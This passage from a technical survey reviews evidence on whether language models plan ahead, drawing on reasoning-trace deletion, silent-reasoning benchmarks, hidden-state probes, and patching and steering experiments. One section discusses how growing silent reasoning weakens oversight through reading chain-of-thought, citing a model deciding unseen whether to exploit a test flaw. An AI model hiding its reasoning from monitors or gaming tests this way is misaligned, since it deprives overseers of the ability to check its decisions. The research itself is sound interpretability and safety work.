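A good fit between a rule and a model's moves shows only a correlation. To test how written reasoning affects the choice of move, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave each model its shortened reasoning as if it had just written it, and made it name a move without reasoning further.

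They always deleted the paragraphs announcing the final decision, since the model could otherwise have repeated its earlier answer. In the next condition, they also deleted all discussion of the chosen move after the trace's opening survey of the board. They then restored some of this material in stages. As a control, they did the same with the rejected candidate with the largest branch in the tree.

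| What the model could still read | Move changed, edits to the chosen move | Move changed, edits to the rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% | Not applicable |
| Nothing from the candidate's branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Only its depth-one paragraphs | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Its depth-one paragraphs and those on the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

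The written reasoning affects which move the model chooses. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in roughly a third to three fifths of cases, while deleting the discussion of a rejected move had almost no effect. Restoring the depth-one paragraphs brought back the original decision nearly every time, and the paragraphs on the opponent's replies added very little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each candidate drives the choice.

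That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. A sentence such as "(1,4) looks strong" mentions only the model's own next move, so it counts as depth one and would be restored with the other depth-one paragraphs. But the model may have reached that verdict by working through the deeper lines that the researchers later deleted. It would then be in the same position as the note-follower at the fork. The experiment shows that a model can keep its decision without rereading its deeper lines, but those lines may still have shaped the decision when the model first wrote them.

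Changing the deep lines instead of deleting them would match the sensitivity definition more closely. Researchers could rewrite a trace so that a line ending in a win at the fifth ply ends in a loss, remove any verdict based on the old result, and let the model continue reasoning. They could also restrict the test to positions where the shallow and deep evaluations favour different moves. On an ordinary turn the two may well agree, and then even a model that relied on deep search would make the same move without it.

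The table also shows that with the whole branch removed, the three models still chose the same move in about 68%, 61% and 40% of cases. They could still see the board, and the trace still contained the opening survey, in which the model often looks for threats. A model might have found the move again from either of these, using computation that never appeared in the text and that an analysis of written reasoning would therefore miss.

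### The comparison with people

Human players of the same game seem to search more deeply. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead and that experts look further than beginners. Their tree-search model also predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did, the reverse of the result for language models.

The two sets of figures come from different procedures, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can directly observe a person's search tree, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the depth that best explained people's moves. The average of 1.78 plies for language models comes from counting the plies they wrote down. People who had to write out their thoughts might also record fewer plies than they considered. A fairer comparison would use the same method for both, inferring language models' planning depth from their moves alone.

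How far ahead people plan also depends on experience. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. They built a model of a beginner who looks no more than one step ahead, checks whether a move advances their own goal or blocks the opponent's, and chooses with some randomness. In one experiment, 238 people judged how a game was likely to end before playing it. The beginner model explained 81% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 65% for a version that searched about five plies deep and used a more elaborate scoring function. The beginner model also captured people's moves in their first game reasonably well.

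The language models in the tournament had the rules and the current board but no practice games, so first-time players may be a better comparison for them than experts. Myopic choices are fairly ordinary for beginners. Oddly, though, the models wrote out deeper lines of play, as an expert might, and then chose more as beginners do.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The transformer, the type of network behind these models, may be bad at carrying a value back through a long text to the decision it bears on. The models may instead have learned to respond to striking threats. Or they may give less weight to deep lines because those lines are often wrong. If a model has a 90% chance of tracking the board correctly at each ply, a four-ply line is correct only about 66% of the time, and ignoring it could be sensible.

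If unreliable lines are the problem, a stronger model that tracks the board better should begin to act on its deep search, but if the network has trouble carrying values back from later positions, greater accuracy may not help much. The tournament cannot show which explanation is right, and its entrants are well behind the current frontier.

### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also remove written reasoning by requiring the model to answer immediately. The first token of the answer must then come from a single pass through the layers for that position. If the answer is right, the model either remembered it or worked it out in its hidden states. This is a purely behavioural test of silent reasoning, and outsiders can run it on any model whose written reasoning they can switch off or suppress.

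*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes two sets of problems for this purpose. One contains 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". The answer is 2034. Getting there takes six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before: −805, then −27, then 1836, then −1901, and finally 2034. A person would probably write some of these numbers down, but the model has to produce the answer with none of them on the page. Because a program generates the problems, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

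The other set contains 907 mostly easy competition problems, about 600 from an American middle-school contest and about 300 from fairly obscure Hungarian high-school contests. Memorization is a greater concern with this set because some of the problems, or similar ones, may have been in the training data. A model that recalled a solution would appear to have reasoned silently, just as a player who follows a learned rule appears to have looked ahead.

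A companion post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), applied METR's curve-fitting method to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the time horizon on these problems had been doubling about every nine months.

The human times behind these figures are rougher than METR's. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. As with METR's human times, the doubling time would stay the same if every estimate were off by the same factor, but errors that grow with difficulty would distort it.

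Silent reasoning had therefore been improving, but more slowly than agents that can write. A horizon that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold per year. METR found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for agents released since 2023, which is nearly 7-fold per year. If both trends had continued for a year after Greenblatt's post, the silent horizon would now be around 9 minutes, and the ratio of the agents' horizon to the silent one would have almost tripled. This comparison is only approximate because the two series cover different kinds of task.

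How well a model reasons silently also depends on how much text surrounds the problem. Greenblatt found that recent models do better at mathematics without written reasoning if the prompt repeats the problem several times, or if filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, come before the answer. The extra tokens probably help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute hidden states, and a reader can't tell from the filler what was computed there.

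None of this directly measures lookahead. The arithmetic problem requires the model to carry out steps in order, but not to choose between actions by comparing their consequences. A silent test of lookahead would give the model a game position in which the best move depends on a consequence several plies away and ask for the move immediately. It would also need the precautions described earlier, particularly against learned patterns. Silent mathematics does show that a model can complete several dependent steps without writing them down, which a silent planner would presumably need to do.

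### Claude Mythos 5.2

More recent evidence suggests that this ability has grown considerably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. The finding comes from section 6.6.4.10 of the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version, is the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so it presumably has much the same ability.

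Lindsey's description indicates the direction of the change but not its size. It doesn't establish whether Mythos 5.2 is above Greenblatt's trend, since a model somewhat below the trend could still be much better than its predecessors. But it is evidence against treating 3.5 minutes, a figure for a 2025 model, as the current limit of silent reasoning.

The finding also shows that a short horizon in tokens is compatible with a large amount of silent work. In the arithmetic problem, the answer begins at the next token, so the model's used horizon could be as short as one token even though it had completed five dependent steps. The older picture held that silent reasoning is short because internal studies find plans only a few words long, but those studies measure distance in tokens. An assessor should not take "six tokens ahead" to mean that the model can do little without writing.

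A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write everything out when it has the chance. But people who monitor models by reading their reasoning benefit when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to write down at least some of its thinking. As models get better at reasoning silently, fewer tasks require written reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to monitor internal states directly, and notes that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

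The gap between minutes and days still offers some reassurance about an agent on a week-long job. The agent would probably need notes and written reasoning to keep the whole job on course, and an overseer could read them. But it could perhaps make a single decision within the job without writing down any of its reasoning. For example, a person might need only a few minutes to think through whether to exploit a flaw in a test.

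## What probes of hidden states show

If a model works something out without writing it down, it must do the work in its hidden states, and a probe is the most direct way to look for the result. Probing studies have reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In one study, probes could predict the length, main character and final answer of a response from hidden states before the model had written any of it. In another, they could predict little beyond the next two tokens.

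### Building a probe for the future

When a model must continue a story's first sentence with a new animal character, a probe can test whether the model already represents the animal before it starts writing. A researcher runs the model on many story openings, saves the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, and labels each saved state with the animal that appears in the continuation. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests whether it can predict the remaining labels from the hidden states alone.

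The method for single tokens is the same. The researcher labels the hidden state at position t with the token the model wrote at position t + k, and repeats this for each distance k. Because the labels come from the model's own output, the probe learns to predict what this model will write rather than what a good continuation would be.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small neural networks as probes in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. They trained the probes on 60% of the examples, kept 20% for validation and tested on the last 20%. They also searched for the best combination of network size and model layer, trying 11 sizes at every layer, which makes 352 candidates for a model with 32 layers. With that many candidates, the best one would score well on the test data by chance alone, so the choice has to be based on other data.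 *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a strict version of this precaution, in which the layer is chosen using only the training data.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe called Tele-Lens. It passes one hidden state through a small trained adapter and then through the model's own output layer, which turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The adapter also receives k, the distance to the token being predicted, so the probe can make a separate prediction for each of the next eight tokens.

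A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could work out anything they contain about the future from the same text. For example, if the model always picks its most likely token, a second copy of it would predict the continuation perfectly. A successful probe therefore shows that the model has already done some of the computation that leads from the text to the later output. To find out how much, the researcher needs to compare the probe with a weaker predictor that is given only the text.

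### Where the encoded horizon ends

The results below are invented and cover probes for five distances. A prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the top five guesses. The text-only predictor is a small model that sees the preceding text but not the hidden states.

| Tokens ahead | Probe | Guess from word frequencies | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 25% | 80% |
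| 2 | 55% | 25% | 47% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| 8 | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 16 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The encoded horizon is 8 tokens if the probe only has to beat word frequencies, 4 if it has to beat the text-only predictor, and 2 if it has to be right more than half the time. With 200 test examples, each accuracy is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so the 3-point lead over word frequencies at 8 tokens would be indistinguishable from noise, though it would be clear with 20,000 examples. A larger probe might raise the accuracies in the first column at every distance.

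*Where's the Plan?* tested how well linear probes could predict upcoming tokens in general text from the hidden states of three large open models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at 8 tokens ahead it was no better than a word-frequency baseline in any layer. However, probes could predict an upcoming rhyme at about the same distance.

How much a probe seems to add can depend on the baseline, and word frequencies are an easy baseline to beat. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to shortcuts. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a sensitive case above an insensitive one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored about 0.76, which was 0.11 more than a classifier using the words of the text. But a baseline fitted to the model's uncertainty scored 0.73, and with only 135 families of problems,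 the probe's lead over that baseline could easily be due to chance.

Another useful comparison is to probe a model that did not produce the output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states predicted which prompts would derail the model, with a peak balanced accuracy of 87%. An identical probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not written any of the responses, reached 72%. Much of what the first probe detected must have been a property of the prompts, since ambiguous prompts are more likely to derail a model and any competent model represents ambiguity.

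The right baseline also depends on the target. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a single linear layer can predict how many tokens remain in a response. But if most responses in a dataset have similar lengths, a probe could do fairly well by always guessing the median, or by counting down as the response goes on. The study therefore compares the probe with both strategies.

### Probes that memorise

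A large probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Testing on new examples does not fully prevent this, because they contain many of the same words as the old ones. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) paired a real task with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word appeared. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label.

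Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have scored nearly as high on meaningless labels, so its result is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer seems to matter. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

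A study of future output needs a control for the shortcuts its probes are likely to use. In written reasoning, one shortcut is position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing early states from late ones. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the 0-to-1 ranking score described above.

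Some researchers have criticised control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. Hewitt and Liang's measure would rank it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. This is probably because the control labels depend on which word is present, and hidden states encode that information. A high control score may therefore reflect what the hidden states contain as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

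Random labels test whether a probe is memorising, but they don't test whether later text is predictable from earlier text, which is a more serious gap for research on planning. If stories that begin at a pond usually go on to feature a frog, a highly selective probe could predict the frog by reading "pond" in the hidden states, whether or not the model had planned for one. Only a comparison with a predictor that uses the text alone would reveal this.

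### A whole response or two tokens

Dong and colleagues probed the hidden states at the end of the prompt for six features of the coming response: its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, whether that option would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual claim correctly. The probes predicted all six better than chance in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small probes were enough, since accuracy stopped improving before 128 hidden units. The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less well. Within each model family, they worked better on the larger models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

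Some of this could come from a shortcut in the first token. If half the prompts require an answer in French and half in English, a probe that detects only the language can separate "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" without detecting anything else about the answer. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by having the models explain before choosing an option, so that the first words would not reveal the choice. But the prompt can still contain clues. For example, a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may just be detecting how hard the question is.

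Xu and colleagues probed hidden states throughout the chain of thought on 12 tasks in two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to reason more directly, as a kind of upper bound. One task, Parity, is to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing, and at each step the researchers used Tele-Lens to predict the final answer. Its accuracy stayed between 49% and 52% until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97% for the trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B.

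Token predictions were also accurate only a short way ahead. For the trained model, top-five accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens, except on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Tele-Lens could predict the total length of the reasoning on Parity, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input list. It could not reliably predict reasoning length on a graph path-finding task, where the length of the input does not reveal it.

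The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dong and colleagues mostly asked coarse questions, such as which of four animals would appear, while the two-token result is about exact words. Someone who starts to describe a holiday may know that the story will be short and involve a lost suitcase without knowing what the tenth word will be. The studies roughly agree where they overlap. Both used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and found that the answer was partly decodable at the start.

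Parity is different because even a count that is 95% complete leaves odd and even equally likely. The models also answered Parity at close to chance without written reasoning, so the probe could hardly have found an answer that the model could not yet compute. The result therefore shows a limit on what these two models can compute silently. A model that is better at silent reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to be, might have the answer earlier.

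Xu and colleagues call the early signal on easier tasks a "gist". On almost all tasks, it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond immediately, so it probably did not come from a finished line of reasoning. They also made the model skip its reasoning when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 12% of those in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

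Hanna and Ameisen question whether even the coarse signal is a plan. In an appendix, they repeated the animal experiment with 1,000 story openings, keeping only the cases with the four most common animals. Their probes for Llama-3-8B reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to the original result. Then they paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied all the hidden states at the last token of the first prompt into the run on the second. If those states contained the choice of animal, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. Every model they tested did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal did not change.

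They also point out that the models write little before the animal that is specific to it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but "cat" would have fitted just as well. Their second condition for planning, that the later word shapes the words before it, is probably not met.

This is good evidence that the information at the end of the prompt does not determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model has not chosen one. The swap did not change the hidden states of the story's first sentence, and the model can attend to them at every later token. It could have stored its choice there, or made the same choice again. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a planned animal may depend on several features and that an intervention would have to change them all.

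### Measuring dependence without a trained probe

*Internal Planning in Language Models* tries to avoid trained probes altogether. One of its objections is that a probe's error depends on how variable the target is, as well as on how much the hidden states reveal about it. Suppose X is a random whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly, although X contains no information about it. It often gets the second wrong, although X carries about 1.66 bits of information about it. Comparing the two errors would wrongly suggest that X reveals more about the first target than the second.

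Their alternative is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two codes A and B, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when the codes are independent. Estimating it directly from hidden states would be hopeless, because even a short prompt in the grammar task produces about 135,000 numbers. They therefore trained one network to compress everything the model computed for the prompt into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the last hidden state before each later token into one of 64. Then they counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

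In the grammar task, the dependence was strongest for the first generated token and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. It did not fall this way in the path-finding task, where the model reads a shuffled list of connections and writes a route between a fixed start and a fixed goal. When there were two places to fill in between them, the prompt's code was more informative about the second than the first. With four places, the dependence stayed fairly high throughout. The model may be working backwards from the goal, or the last place before the goal may simply be easier to identify from the list of connections. Mutual information does not distinguish between these explanations.

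For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary probes on a larger grammar model with 0.3 billion parameters. These probes used all the prompt's hidden states to predict each later token. Their accuracy was clearly better than chance only for the next token, and was flat beyond that. A second set of probes, trained to predict the later hidden states, was no more informative. The researchers attribute these results to the huge number of inputs and outputs. Mutual information did show a clear trend on the same model, falling rapidly with distance as it had in the smaller ones.

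The compressed codes discard most of the detail. The results are relative to the strongest dependence within each task, so they can't show that one task involves twice as much planning as another. The researchers also used only small models that they had trained themselves. Like a probe's accuracy, mutual information can show that the hidden states contain information about the future without showing that the model uses it.

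### Future information without a plan

This can happen in several ways. The text may be predictable, as with the pond and the frog, or the hidden states may encode something else that tends to go with the later output, such as the difficulty of a question. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a model may represent only the layout of its environment, from which the decoder then reconstructs the future. The habit agent at the fork would be an example, since it had processed the map but ignored the distant payoff.

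A model may also hold information that it doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode linguistic properties of a sentence even when these are irrelevant to the task. Similarly, each problem in the path-finding experiments had two correct routes and a decoy that did not reach the goal. On the short routes, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model didn't use as with the decoy, and on the longer ones about 1.5 times as much. A probe for the unused route might therefore succeed even though the model was about to write something else.

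Training may also explain why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Each hidden state affects the prediction of the next token and, through later positions, the predictions of tokens further on. Training adjusts the model to reduce all these errors together. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible results. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. A probe could predict later tokens from the hidden state in both cases, but only in pre-caching does the model prepare for them using computation that could have gone towards predicting the next token.

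"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether a model computes information specifically for later tokens (pre-caching) or whether the information it computes for the current token also happens to help later (breadcrumbs). It compares normal models with models trained "myopically", which means blocking the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier hidden states. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but it never learns to improve them for the sake of later tokens. If it predicts text as well as a normal model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance.

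The first experiment tested whether models can learn to pre-cache at all. The model read a series of random numbers x, and at each position it usually had to repeat the current number, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Two-layer models learned to compute sin(10x) as soon as each number arrived, before they might need it. They did this even when p was 1%, which left a 90% chance that a given value would never be needed. Myopic models did much worse. The probe results are unusually easy to interpret because sin(10x) has almost no linear relationship to x, so a linear probe could not have computed it from the input.

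Natural language gave a different result. A normally trained 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design had an average prediction error of 3.28, against 3.40 for a myopic one and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier hidden states at all. Access to earlier positions therefore reduced the error by 2.05, and the myopic model lost only 0.12 of that reduction, or about 6%. In small models, then, most of the useful information about later text seems to be breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so the result is weak evidence about how much pre-caching they do.

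A small gap does not rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense either. When a model has to choose between "a" and "an", representing "accountant" helps it predict the very next token, so even myopic training could produce this representation. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that in late layers, at the point where a model chooses the article, a probe can forecast the model's prediction for the following word with up to about 90% top-five agreement, far better than at matched control positions. Wu and colleagues would call such a representation a breadcrumb, while Hanna and Ameisen would call it a plan if it also had the causal effects they require.

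### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer. Tele-Lens predicted final answers best from layers between the middle and the end of the network, while Dong and colleagues found that response length was easiest to read in the middle layers and the choice of animal in later ones. Xu and colleagues' main two-token result comes from the last layer.

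The information may also be in a format that the probe can't read. In a model trained on the board game Othello, researchers first found a nonlinear representation of the board, which a linear probe would have missed. Later work found a linear one in the same model by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The same problem could affect results that seem to show a plan fading. Dong and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell in the middle of a response and recovered near the end, which they read as a shift from overall planning to local, word-by-word writing. But they were reusing probes trained on the end of the prompt, and the model may store the same information differently once it has started to write.

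A probe trained on too little data can also miss information that the hidden states contain. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, cutting the training set substantially reduced the probes' accuracy on grammatical relations between words, even though the hidden states had not changed. This is a particular risk in studies of long responses, because each example requires a complete run of the model and yields only one final answer to predict.

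A probe may miss an agent's plan because the researcher applies it at the wrong moment. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) had agents write plans for 80 household tasks in a text-based simulator, then measured a plan-related contrast in their hidden states. The contrast was about four times weaker at the second action than at the first, and the drop was similar for plans of three or four actions and plans of six to eight. A probe at the fifth action might find almost nothing, even though the agent could still reread the plan in its text.

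## What changing hidden states shows

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see what the model then writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that made Claude 3.5 Haiku end the carrot couplet with "habit". The model's original second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the ending.

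### Three ways to change a couplet

In ablation, the researcher finds the part of the hidden state that represents "rabbit", sets it to zero, and lets the model continue. A different ending suggests that the model was relying on that representation.

Activation patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example, replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Here the replacement could be the state at the line break after "He saw a carrot and took it away". If the second line then ends in "day" or "hay", the copied state carried the rhyme and later positions used it.

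Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state. One common way to get a direction is to average the hidden states at the line break over many lines that end in an "-ay" sound, then subtract the average over lines that end like "grab it". If h is the original hidden state, v the direction and α the strength, the new state is

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the "-ay" rhyme, and a negative α pushes it away. The researcher can set α to any value, but a large α can produce a hidden state that the model would never reach by itself.

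### The planned rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues had to find the features for "rabbit" before they could suppress them. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Many of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes.

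The researchers intervened on the original model. At one position after another, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The word "like", in the middle of the line, also depended on the plan. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and without them the model chose a transition that suited "habit".

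Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. One of the published "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

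Injecting "green" shows that the model can write towards a word that the researchers placed at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit", which the model had put there itself, is better evidence that it does this in normal use. It is unclear how often it does so. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

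### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The "rabbit" features affected both the last word and the words before it, so the couplet meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for forward and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same two effects in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant".

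All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models wrote it every time. When the answer was "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

To check whether the planned noun caused the model's choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for that noun to zero in sentences that each model got right. This made "an" less likely. In sentences that each model got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, which made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can write "a" by default.

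Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for "accountant" push the output towards "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they boosted the noun features again while freezing all the others, most of the effect disappeared, so the noun features seem to work largely through separate features for choosing an article. They also found similar planning for "is" in "there is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that the model treats the phrase as one long word, as it might with "an accountant". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

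The planned noun in these sentences is only the second word the model has to write. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and the results were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even the largest rhymed only about 60% of the time without interference, so this is evidence of forward planning.

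For backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and each original line, then steered the model to finish both with the new rhyme. If the model had planned the steered line around the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish, but the model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. Tracing the features suggested that this happens because the model starts the second line with little preparation and looks back to the first line to retrieve the rhyme only near the end.

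Only a few couplets from the 14-billion-parameter model involved features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with features like this in simple stories, the larger models sometimes built a whole phrase to fit the word, though in most outputs they did not. These models may be starting to plan phrases, but there is little sign that they plan whole lines.

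### A rhyme that is readable but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui applied probing and patching to rhyming couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and the two methods gave conflicting results.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probes, and each model then wrote its own second lines. Ma and Rui trained linear probes at the line break and at the first token of the second line to predict the rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe was clearly better, so information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line break. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On this evidence, the largest models in all three families appear to prepare the rhyme before starting the second line.

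For the patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differ in one word and have similar meanings but different rhymes. One line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner ended in "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" line, replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" run, and counted how often the finished couplet rhymed with "fear". They sampled 20 completions per pair, which made 100 for each position and layer. The table shows the results when they replaced the states in every layer at once.

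| Model | Rhyme switched, patch at the last word of line one | Rhyme switched, patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When Gemma-3-27B is patched one layer at a time, only the patch at the last word has an effect in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect moves to the line break, where it peaks at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The model apparently copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break and reads it from there. Most of this copying depends on five attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to later ones. When Ma and Rui changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme switched 57% of the time.

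In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer. Their encoded horizon reaches the rhyming word, about eight tokens away, but this patch gives no evidence that their used horizon reaches that far.

The two models still rhyme, and this result doesn't rule out planning. They use information held at the last word of the first line, which is available to every later position. Patching that word in an early layer is close to editing the word itself, so the high figures in the middle column mainly confirm that the rhyme depends on the first line. They don't show when the model picks its own rhyming word. It could use the information at "fright" to pick "night" three words into the second line, or only at the end.

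The prompts Ma and Rui list also include the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". A patch could not alter those words, and the score counts only the final rhyme. The experiment therefore tests forward planning and provides little evidence about backward planning.

Five pairs of lines is a very small sample, and in Gemma-3-27B the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another. The contrast between models is still convincing for these prompts, because the confidence intervals for line-break patching in every other model stay at or below 21%. As a control at the last word, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state with zeros or with the hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. This rarely produced the target rhyme, so general damage doesn't explain the switches. They don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs from the rest.

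### Steering 23 models

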